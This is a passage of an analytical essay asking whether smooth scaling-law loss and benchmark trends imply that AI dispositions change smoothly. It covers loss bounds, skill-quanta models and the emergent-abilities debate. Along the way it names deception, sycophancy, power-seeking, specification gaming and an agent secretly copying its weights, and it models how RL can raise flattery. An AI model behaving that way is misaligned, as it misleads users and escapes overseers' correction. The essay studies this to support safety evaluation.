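# Do smooth loss and benchmark trends imply that AI dispositions change smoothly?

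## Loss, benchmarks and dispositions

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Researchers have known since 2020 that its prediction error falls in a regular way as developers enlarge the network and train it on more data. Scores on tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning have also risen fairly steadily. Safety researchers also care about whether a model tends to deceive its users, flatter them (sycophancy), act on beliefs about what its grader rewards (reward-seeking), or gather more resources and influence than its task needs (power-seeking). People disagree about whether researchers can use the regular fall in error to anticipate changes in these tendencies, partly because they use "smooth" to mean several different things.

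### Pretraining loss

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the token that follows was given probability p, its "surprise" is −ln p, measured in nats. A token given a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one given 1% has a surprise of 4.6. Pretraining loss is the average surprise over a large body of text, so a lower loss means better prediction. A loss of 2.2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2.2), or about 11%, on the correct token.

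The scaling law relates this loss to the amount of computation spent on training:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

C is the training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). E is the floor, the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. A sets the size of the part that compute can remove, and α sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows.

Suppose the floor is 1.7 nats, α is 0.1, and a model has a loss of 2.70, which is 1.00 above the floor. Ten times the compute multiplies that excess by 10^(−0.1), about 0.79, and the loss drops to 2.49. A hundred times the compute gives 2.33, and a thousand times gives 2.20. Each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before it, but the curve is smooth.

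Those are round numbers for illustration. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the exponents from the 2020 scaling-law study by Kaplan and colleagues as 0.076 for the number of parameters (the network's adjustable weights) and 0.050 for compute. With the first exponent, doubling the parameters cuts the loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss takes roughly 10,000 times as many parameters. Those power laws have no floor term, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving it out can understate an exponent by more than a factor of two.

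Loss trends are regular enough to use for forecasting. Marin, an open model-building project, trained a family of models called Delphi and registered a prediction of the largest one's final loss in advance. According to Marin's model card *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* (2026), the prediction was within 0.2% of the actual loss and took 300 times less compute than the run itself.

Still, the smooth curve is fitted to good runs. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits the formula only to the lowest loss at each level of compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Small-Scale Experiments* that this selection matters in small models. When they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each model size, they saw no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats the law as a local empirical model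 whose slope can differ between regimes.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across billions or trillions of tokens. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no consistent manner of its own. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train it on example conversations so that it learns to reply like an assistant. They next use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the training process updates the weights to make the answers that scored above average more likely. The grader may be a program that checks whether code passes its tests, or another model that imitates the preferences of human raters. Supervised fine-tuning and RL together make up post-training.

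The scaling law above describes only pretraining. Marin states that the Delphi models had no instruction tuning, no RL from human feedback and no safety training, so its very accurate forecast was for models that had not been trained as assistants. RL updates a model to raise the score it gets from a grader, and a formula for next-token loss does not describe that process.

### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Any single benchmark is narrow, so testing organizations combine several. The testing firm Artificial Analysis computes its Intelligence Index from nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a similar composite. The best available score on it has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. For non-reasoning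 models, the rate is 6 points a year. Both trends are steady, but a forecaster still has to know which kind of model comes next before extending either.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A disposition is what a model tends to do, among the things it can do, in a given kind of situation. For example, two models may be equally able to write gushing praise for a bad poem when asked to do it as an exercise. But when a user shows them the same poem and asks for an honest opinion, one points out the clumsy meter and the other calls the poem a triumph. Both models can flatter, but only the second tends to do so when asked for its opinion. Researchers usually measure a disposition as a frequency, such as the share of such conversations in which the model praises work it could have criticized.

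The measurement literature often says "propensity" where this account says "disposition". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction between what a system can do and what it "tends" to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the difference a mathematical form. In a standard model of test-taking, the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is how steeply the chance rises with θ − b, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success in this model. For a propensity, the paper multiplies two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), and rescales the result. The product is a hill-shaped curve, so success is likely only between a lower limit l and an upper limit u.

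Their illustration is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, but a reckless chooser would go for the $500 and an overcautious one would take the $10, even if both could do the arithmetic.

The researchers then pushed models from six families toward one extreme or the other on four tendencies, including risk aversion and the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. Their estimates from one benchmark predicted behavior on held-out tasks, and capabilities and propensities together predicted better than either alone. This is decent evidence that capabilities and propensities are separate quantities, but weaker evidence about how they move together as models grow, because the researchers induced the tendencies and used deliberately easy questions.

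Developers already assess dispositions separately from capabilities. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has an alignment assessment, which covers cheating, overreach and specification gaming (meeting the letter of a goal while missing its point), and separate assessments of dangerous capability levels.

### Continuous along which axis, and predictable by whom

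Continuity means that a small change in one thing brings only a small change in another, so a claim of continuity is incomplete unless it specifies what changes. Here, that could be loss, benchmark scores or dispositions.

One axis is model size. Researchers train a family of models with the same recipe and compare them, as Marin did with runs from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs. Scaling laws describe changes along this axis.

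Another is the training step. Researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during a single training run and test each one. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens.

The last is the release, the step from one published version to the next. Size, data and post-training may all change at once between releases, and the steps can be large. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the model scored 53 on the Intelligence Index. Google's previous model above its cheaper Flash line had scored 30.

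A tendency can change smoothly during training and still jump between releases. For example, if a habit's frequency climbs from 1% to 60% over two thousand steps of RL, anyone who tests every checkpoint will see a gradual increase. Users, who only use the released models, will see one model that rarely shows the habit and a successor that usually does.

In a post on continuity assumptions, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit distinguishes a true discontinuity from a very steep but continuous change, and notes that the two look the same from a distance. In practice, steepness matters more than strict continuity. Continuity helps a safety team only if the team tests at points close enough together to catch the change partway.

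A sudden jump can still be predictable, meaning that someone could have forecast it from earlier measurements. Below about 10^21 FLOPs, the Delphi models score near chance on the benchmarks' pass-or-fail measures, even though the probabilities they assign to correct answers improve smoothly. Marin first forecasts these probabilities, then converts them to scores using an S-shaped curve fitted to other models. This method can predict a rise in scores that looks sudden.

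A gradual change can also be a surprise. For example, a bad habit might appear in 1 conversation in 10,000 and double in frequency with each release. A test of 500 conversations per release would probably find no instance in the first three releases, but after ten doublings the habit would appear in about one conversation in ten. People can also miss a gradual change by measuring the wrong thing. One commenter on Kulveit's post objected that people sometimes learn that a process was continuous only afterward, once they know which variable they should have been watching.

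### The inference

With the terms apart, the argument under examination runs as follows.

1. Pretraining loss falls smoothly as models grow.
2. Therefore capabilities rise smoothly.
3. Therefore dispositions change smoothly.
4. Therefore the next model will behave much like the last one.

Few people would defend the simplest version of the argument that smooth loss and benchmark trends imply smooth changes in dispositions, but published safety plans rely on parts of it. Each step in the argument also draws a conclusion about something different from what its premise describes.

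The inference from loss to capabilities has the most evidence, but that evidence is mixed. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same data and found that models with equal loss scored alike on 12 test sets, whatever their size. On four of the 12, though, scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, a pattern known as an emergent ability. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 (39%).

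Average performance across many tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites a study in which researchers predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's compute. Deception in a particular kind of situation seems more like a single task than an average of 17, which is a reason not to assume it can be predicted as accurately.

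The same paper adopts an "approximate continuity assumption" that general capabilities will scale fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort, though not necessarily with calendar time. The assumption does not cover dispositions. One of the paper's main arguments is that large jumps are rare in any quantity that many people are working hard to improve, because progress then comes from many small contributions that seldom accelerate together. This argument does not transfer easily to dispositions. Thousands of researchers work to raise capability, but nobody is running a comparable program to raise a model's rate of deception, so if that rate rises, it does so as a side effect of something else.

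So inferring smooth changes in dispositions from smooth changes in capabilities needs separate support. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* similarly argues that even when researchers successfully extrapolate scaling trends, it is unclear what those trends imply for behavior. People who expect a "sharp left turn", in which capabilities suddenly generalize widely but alignment does not, reject this inference outright.

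The final step of the argument goes from model sizes to successive releases. Even if dispositions changed smoothly with size, that would be little evidence about two releases that differ in post-training as well as size. Continuity alone also does not guarantee that a release will be "much like the last one", because the gap between releases may be large.

This matters because the main practical method of alignment is to test each model, correct what went wrong and carry the lessons to the next. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI justifies this method by saying that development is continuous, but concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive". MIRI, a research institute far more pessimistic about alignment, asks in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* what "continuous" is supposed to mean there. If dispositions can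 change sharply between one test and the next, the lessons from the first may no longer apply.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a mild case of this problem at OpenAI. The company gave some of its staff a model trained for long-running tasks, and the model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and restored limited use.

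## What a smooth loss curve does and does not fix

A model with low pretraining loss gives roughly the right probabilities to most of the text in its training distribution, so two such models must resemble each other to some extent. A short calculation shows that low loss guarantees little resemblance in answers longer than a sentence or two.

### The limit on next-token predictions

Some of the surprise in text is unavoidable. Suppose that after a certain question half of all writers reply "yes" and half reply "no". A model that gives each reply 50% has an average surprise of 0.69 nats there, and no model can do better. A model that gives "yes" 90% averages 1.20 nats, which is 0.51 more than necessary. This surplus is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the data. It is zero only when the model's probabilities match the data exactly. Averaged over all contexts,

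loss = entropy of the data + KL divergence of the model from the data

where the entropy is the unavoidable part. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, used this identity to interpret the scaling law. On their reading, the floor E estimates the entropy and the shrinking term estimates the divergence, provided that an unlimited model could match the data perfectly. They could not yet estimate the entropy of natural language, and it is still uncertain. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, put the floor for recent web text at 0.317 nats per byte, within a range from 0.260 to 0.334. At about four bytes to a token, that range is roughly 0.3 nats per token wide.

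Now take two models that each have an excess loss of ε, meaning a loss ε nats above the entropy. A natural measure of how differently they predict is total variation distance (TV), the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap. Pinsker's inequality, which *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) applies to language models, limits this distance:

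TV(data, model) ≤ √(KL/2)

Averaged over contexts, each model is therefore within √(ε/2) of the data. The two models may err in opposite directions, so the average distance between them is at most twice that, or √(2ε).

With ε = 0.02, the limit is √0.04 = 0.2. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 50% in a typical context, the other could give it anywhere from 30% to 70%. That is a real constraint, but an excess of 0.02 nats is very optimistic. In the earlier illustration of the scaling law, a thousandfold increase in compute still left the model 0.50 nats above the floor. At ε = 0.5 the limit is 1, which permits any difference, even on a single token.

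Even at ε = 0.02, the guarantee disappears over a longer answer. Excess loss adds up across tokens, so a 100-token passage has 2 nats of it, and the limit on total variation becomes √(2 × 2) = 2. Total variation can never exceed 1, so the limit stops constraining anything once it reaches 1, which happens at 25 tokens.

Suppose half of the comparable 100-token answers in the data are honest and half are lies. An excess loss of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over one answer. If all of that excess came from the choice between honesty and lying, one model could answer honestly 99.5% of the time and another 0.5% of the time, and both would have this same excess loss.

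Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) proved in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* that a worst-case limit of this kind cannot be improved, and they found a version of the problem in real models. On human-written text, GPT-2 was as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 23.7 equally likely ones. On text it had generated itself, the number rose to 61.2. Current models stay coherent for far longer than GPT-2 did, but a low loss per token does not guarantee that they will.

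Real models probably differ much less than they could in the worst case. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the disagreement by pooling the predictions of similar-sized models. If pooling lowers the loss, the models were making different mistakes, and any excess loss that remains is error they share. For Marin's Delphi family, the fitted curves imply that ten times as many parameters cuts the disagreement by about 37% and the shared error by about 53%. Larger models therefore agree more closely with one another, which is mild support for continuity, but the disagreement shrinks more slowly than the shared error.

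### Rare behavior in an average

Pinsker's inequality limits the average difference, which can be tiny even when a few cases differ completely. Suppose a behavior depends on one token in a million, such as the word with which someone in a transcript admits or denies breaking a rule. If training raises the probability of the actual word from 0.01 to 0.99, the loss on those tokens falls from 4.605 nats to 0.010. The average loss across all tokens falls by a millionth of that difference, or about 0.0000046 nats.

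This effect would be too small to see on a loss curve. Marin's forecast was off by only 0.2%, but on a loss of 2.2 that is 0.0044 nats, roughly a thousand times the size of the effect. A corpus of ten trillion tokens would still contain ten million tokens of this kind, so the model would have plenty of examples to learn from.

Most of the average loss also comes from tokens the model predicts badly, whether or not anyone cares about them. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) recorded the losses of the open Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. Losses near zero were by far the most common but added little to the mean, which came mostly from tokens with losses of about 3.5 to 7 nats. A word that determines whether an answer is honest may be easy to predict in most places it occurs, and so add little to the average.

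A loss curve can also flatten while much is still changing. Henighan and colleagues trained image generators of increasing size and then fine-tuned them to classify photographs. Classification kept improving along a power law even at sizes where the generators' own loss had almost stopped falling.

### Jumps that add up to a smooth curve

Averaging can also conceal sudden changes. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed that a network learns discrete skills, or "quanta", each of which it either has or lacks. Suppose the k-th most useful skill helps on a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and models learn the most useful skills first. Once a model has learned n skills, its excess loss is proportional to the combined share of the skills still missing, which shrinks roughly as n^(−α). The loss then follows a power law, like the scaling law, even though the model learns each skill in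 a jump. To test the idea, the researchers trained small networks on 500 separate puzzles, some far more common than others. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different puzzles, while the total loss followed a smooth power law. Language models fit the theory less well. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. The researchers wrote that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

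Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) later studied larger models in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They followed individual tokens through more than 110 pretraining runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. A typical token's loss stayed flat, fell over a short stretch of training and then leveled off. The drops had similar shapes, and the researchers could reproduce the smooth loss curve's rate of decline using the timing of the drops and one shared shape. However, they fitted a single S-shaped curve to each token's loss, which picks out the largest drop and blurs any smaller ones.

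A given token's loss also dropped at about the same point in repeated runs, so someone who had watched one run could predict the drops in the next.

The order in which a network learns skills depends on more than how often each skill is useful. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained networks on 64 puzzles of similar difficulty. The networks generally learned the common ones first, and the total loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on the median puzzle. When puzzles built on one another, the order also depended on what the network had already learned. Changing only how often each puzzle appeared could switch a network from learning the simpler parts first to mostly learning the composite puzzles directly.

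*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes the 2023 model for largely ignoring such dependencies between skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a rival "Domino" model, in which skills are learned one after another, that also produces a power law. We therefore can't tell from the smooth curve alone which process produced it.

Even the loss on a single example may hide a jump. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a small model to add three-digit numbers. They first grouped the digits of its answers by the shape of their loss curves, hoping to isolate the digits that required carrying a 1, but only 51% of the digits in the best group required a carry. They then split each digit's loss according to the directions in which the model's weights were moving. This produced a group in which 97% did, and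 it revealed sudden changes that were not visible in the ordinary curves. The method takes a lot of compute, and they tried it only on models of up to 40 million parameters.

Henighan and colleagues, however, found that the loss on individual images fell with model size in the same way as the average did. But the loss on each image was itself an average over at least 192 tokens. All of these experiments concern skill at prediction. They show that a smooth total loss is poor evidence that its parts change smoothly, but they do not show that dispositions change abruptly.

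### Equal loss, different behavior

The Pinsker limit holds only on the training distribution, which here means text like the pretraining corpus. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes how models can differ outside it. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples like the training data that developers keep back for testing. The paper gives cases from medical imaging, clinical risk prediction, language processing and other fields in which such models behaved very differently from one another in deployment.

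For a language model, the unfamiliar case might be an auditor asking an AI agent whether it has copied its own weights to another server. Little pretraining text resembles this exchange, so two models that predict ordinary interviews and thrillers equally well might continue it differently, one as a compliance interview and the other as a science-fiction thriller.

*From Approximation to Emergence* gives a general upper limit on a model's error in a new setting. The limit has three parts: the model's error in the old setting, the difference between the two settings, and a term for whether any single model could do well in both. Lower pretraining loss reduces only the first. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that models differing only in their random seed disagreed more about specialized text (chess games, chemical formulas, music notation and formal proofs) than about ordinary web text, though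 the disagreement still shrank as models got larger.

Some evidence suggests that loss fixes more than it does in this worst case. In the models of Du and colleagues, benchmark scores tracked loss, although those models shared a corpus, a tokenizer and an architecture. Henighan and colleagues trained models on generated math problems and tested them on harder ones. Success on the harder problems depended mainly on how well a model did on the training distribution, and model size made no further difference.

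However, both results are about tasks with correct answers. Training to predict accurate text pushes every model toward the correct sum, but not toward admitting a mistake, because the corpus contains both people who admit their mistakes and people who cover them up. A good predictor has to be able to continue both kinds of text, and its loss does not determine which kind it will produce when the context is ambiguous.

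### One base model, many characters

Developers could fine-tune one copy of a base model on transcripts of a blunt tutor and another on transcripts of a fawning salesman. The two resulting assistants would have different dispositions but the same pretraining loss curve.

RL can separate the copies further. In a common setup, the developers reward the model for high scores but penalize it for moving away from the model it started as. *From Approximation to Emergence* derives the ideal result of this trade-off:

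new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

Here r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model flatters a would-be poet in 10% of its answers, and the grader scores flattery higher by 4β. The odds of flattery rise by a factor of e^4, or about 55, which raises its frequency from 10% to 86%. A grader that instead scores candor higher by 4β would lower the frequency from 10% to 0.2%. The pretraining loss is the same in both cases, because only the grader differs.

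The starting model still matters because, in this idealized setup, RL multiplies existing probabilities and so cannot produce an answer that the starting model gives zero probability. Language models give nearly every sequence of tokens some probability, but many answers are so unlikely that training would never sample them.

### What lower loss does support

Pretraining therefore affects dispositions by determining what post-training starts from. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a model can be fully calibrated while ignoring the context. If it always predicts each word at its overall frequency in the language, the words it gives a 5% chance do turn up 5% of the time. But it produces the same jumble of words after every prompt, so it has no character for a prompt to bring out. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also show that a calibrated model's excess loss is exactly the information about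 the next token in the context that the model fails to use.

Some of that information concerns who is writing and why. Michaud and colleagues observe that predicting a conversation between two physicists requires knowing a lot of physics. Similarly, predicting the next line of a swindler's email requires some grasp of what the swindler wants and what the victim is likely to believe, and predicting a careful auditor's reply requires knowing what would make an auditor suspicious. As the loss falls, a model should become able to imitate more kinds of text and people, so prompts and post-training should be able to bring out a wider range of dispositions.

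This argument infers what a model can imitate from what good prediction requires. A wider range of characters includes better honest advisers as well as better liars, and the loss does not determine which of them users will meet. The range may also widen unevenly. Some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a threshold, and a character that depends on one of them might become available just as abruptly.

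## How a metric can make gradual improvement look sudden

Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether language models acquire some abilities abruptly or only seem to. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of examples in which scores stay at the level of guessing as scale increases, then climb well above it. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then did much better at about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern but needed about 10^23 FLOPs.

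People misread the flat stretch at the time. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google later beat chance on the same test with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model of the same general kind. Parameter count alone doesn't determine when a model will beat chance. On 14 other tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while the larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data.

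Wei and colleagues also considered whether the scoring had produced the jumps. On six tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answers and found that it fell even among small models whose scores stayed flat. They still thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, because some jumps occurred on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get partly right, and because they could not use the loss to predict the scale at which a score would start to rise.

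### From single tokens to whole answers

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion about scoring into a quantitative theory, the metric-artifact account. Suppose an answer is n tokens long, the model has probability p of getting each token right, and its errors are independent. A grader who accepts only a perfect answer will then report a score of about

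exact-match accuracy ≈ p^n

For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all 20 right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

The model in the last row is only moderately better at each token than the model in the first, but its score is about 70 times higher. At per-token accuracies lower than the first row's, improvement is practically invisible. At p = 0.70 the score is 0.08%, so a model would get every question wrong on a 500-question test about two times in three.

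The last column is close to token edit distance, the gentler metric that Schaeffer and colleagues used. This is the number of tokens someone would have to change, insert or delete to correct an answer. It is roughly n(1 − p), so it falls in a straight line as p rises.

If the average loss on the answer's n tokens is ℓ nats, then the probability p of getting each token right is about e^(−ℓ), and the score, p^n, is about e^(−nℓ). The score reaches 37% when the total loss over the answer, nℓ, falls to 1 nat. A longer answer needs a lower loss per token to reach that score, so its score begins to rise at a larger model size.

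The rise also looks more abrupt when a test has too few questions to tell a small score from zero, or when there are few large models to test. When Schaeffer and colleagues did their work, OpenAI gave the public access to only four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so they could not test one between the last two sizes.

The formula fits a famous result on three-digit addition. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), cites a 2022 finding by Ganguli and colleagues that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Taking −ln of each score gives a total surprise of 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22 nats. Between the first two models, the number of parameters grew 2.2-fold and the surprise fell by a factor of 1.8. If the surprise kept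 falling along the same power law, the largest model would score about 72%, or anywhere from 60% to 83% allowing for rounding in the first two scores. The actual 80% is within that range, so someone with the first two results and the right formula could have forecast the jump fairly well.

The pretraining loss curve would have been little help in predicting this jump. From the second model to the third, the surprise on the sums fell about 11-fold while the model grew 13-fold. With the scaling-law exponent of 0.076 for parameters, the same growth would cut pretraining loss by about 18%. The improvement underlying the jump was smooth but much steeper than the improvement in average loss.

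Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent. If a model's mistakes come in clusters, more of its answers are perfect than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, a model that gets 90% of its tokens right could get 90% of its answers perfect and the rest entirely wrong. Its exact-match score would be 90% instead of the 12% the formula predicts, so the metric would not distort anything.

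### Three tests of the account

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact match, scores for answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest model. When they rescored the same answers by token edit distance, performance improved gradually. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^n predicts. The GPT-3 test is the most convincing of their three, because the models' answers stayed the same and only the scoring changed.

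"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks. If models acquire abilities abruptly, the jumps should appear under most reasonable metrics, but at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 metrics showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the entries. Multiple-choice grade gives a model 1 if it assigns the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because many of the 39 metrics are specialized (several measure gender bias), while exact match and multiple choice are common ways to test ability.

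"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the explanation more directly on LaMDA, whose outputs were public. It rescored tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped, using the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer. The jumps disappeared. To see why this could happen, suppose a question has two options and the probability of the correct one rises from 0.49 to 0.51. The grade goes from 0 to 1, while the squared gap shrinks only from 0.26 to 0.24.

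Even when each question has a threshold, the average score jumps only if many questions cross theirs at about the same model size. If one question crosses at 1 billion parameters, another at 3 billion and another at 20 billion, the average rises gradually.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell steadily as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a model classified every character in a sequence correctly. These experiments prove that a metric can create the appearance of emergence, but not that it did so in any particular language task.

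Chance may also explain some of the reported cases. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, which makes tens of thousands of possible curves. A search through that many curves will find some that look abrupt by chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some reported abilities appeared to be mirages, but that nothing in their work ruled out real ones. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, published an article about the paper with a bolder section heading, "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". That does not follow from the paper's three tests, because the first two reanalyzed the results of existing language models and the third used small image networks.

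### Jumps that survive a finer metric

Du and colleagues checked whether a finer metric would remove the thresholds they had found at a pretraining loss of about 2.2. They rescored two of the four test sets, MMLU and C-Eval, both sets of four-option exam questions. They used two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The probability of the correct option stayed at chance until the loss fell to the threshold, and then rose.

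The Brier score started to improve earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement was not progress on the task. A model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% gets a better score, 0.75, although it makes no more use of the question. An improvement that stops at 0.75 therefore shows only that a model has learned to spread its probability across the options. The models Du and colleagues studied did not get below 0.75 until the loss passed the threshold. They suspect that something similar explains the LaMDA result. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options, as the published values suggest, then only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on those tasks.

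This is good evidence that some thresholds do not come from the metric. However, the change that remained under the continuous metrics was a bend in the curve, after which scores climbed gradually as the loss fell further below 2.2. Du and colleagues also applied those metrics only to the exam questions. The metric could still partly explain the thresholds on the other two test sets, which were math word problems scored by exact match.

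Berti and colleagues object to the earlier paper's use of edit distance in its arithmetic experiment. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. If a model answers 2724, only one digit is wrong, so the answer counts as nearly correct under edit distance even though it is off by 7,000. They also object that the graph showing smooth improvement with the larger test used a logarithmic scale for accuracy. On that scale, a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% takes up no more room than a rise from 0.1% to 1%.

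Both points are fair, but they concern different claims. Edit distance is a poor measure of whether someone should trust a model with sums, but it is a reasonable way to test whether the model's answers were getting closer to correct before any were perfect, which was the point in dispute. Similarly, the logarithmic graph is good evidence that small models had some ability and that it grew continuously, but a user who cares about correct sums would still notice a very large difference between the last two models.

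The survey's other main criticism is of the BIG-Bench analysis, which used an "emergence score", the gap between a model family's best and worst results divided by the typical difference between one model and the next. According to Berti and colleagues, a case had to score above 100 to count. In their example, four models get 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The gap is 85 points and the typical step is 10, so the emergence score is only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. A cutoff that strict would miss many real cases. The criticism does not apply to the analysis of Wei's list, which people had compiled by looking at the curves.

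Berti and colleagues also point out that a few tasks in the 2022 data, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, showed jumps even under metrics that give partial credit. But partial credit does not guarantee a smooth metric. The translation result used BLEU, which compares runs of up to four words in a translation with runs in a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues note that BLEU can give a perfect three-word translation a score of zero, because it has no four-word run to match. In their simulations, BLEU also changed sharply when the error rate per token changed slightly.

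In a cleaner example from the survey, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how models learn facts by mixing made-up biographies into a large collection of web text. They varied both the size of the model and the share of biographies. Below a critical share, a model memorized almost nothing from the biographies, even after seeing each fact thousands of times, but above that share it learned them. A similar transition occurred as model size increased, and both transitions appeared in the loss on held-out data. Loss is a continuous metric, and jumps were supposed to disappear under continuous metrics, so the metric-artifact account cannot explain this case.

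The survey also describes a 2025 study in which Sun and Wang pooled results from many models. They analyzed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. All twelve curves were continuous, with no sharp transitions, although some fell as well as rose. But a pooled curve is weak evidence about any single model family. The models had different developers and training data, and if each family crossed a threshold at a different size, the average across families would still be smooth. Comparing single training runs at each size can instead make a gradual change look sudden, because repeated runs can split into clusters of successes and failures.

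A smooth metric can also hide a real change. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Its loss curve showed nothing unusual, but counts of the words it produced showed a point where random fragments gave way to real words. The result comes from a single, very small model, so it shows only that this can happen.

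### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

The metric doesn't fully explain why scores are hard to predict. A forecaster could try to predict the probability of each correct answer and then convert it into a score, but *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) found that prediction fails at the conversion. The study used five families of models and twelve well-known multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, it measured how closely the model's result tracked training compute at every stage of the scoring.

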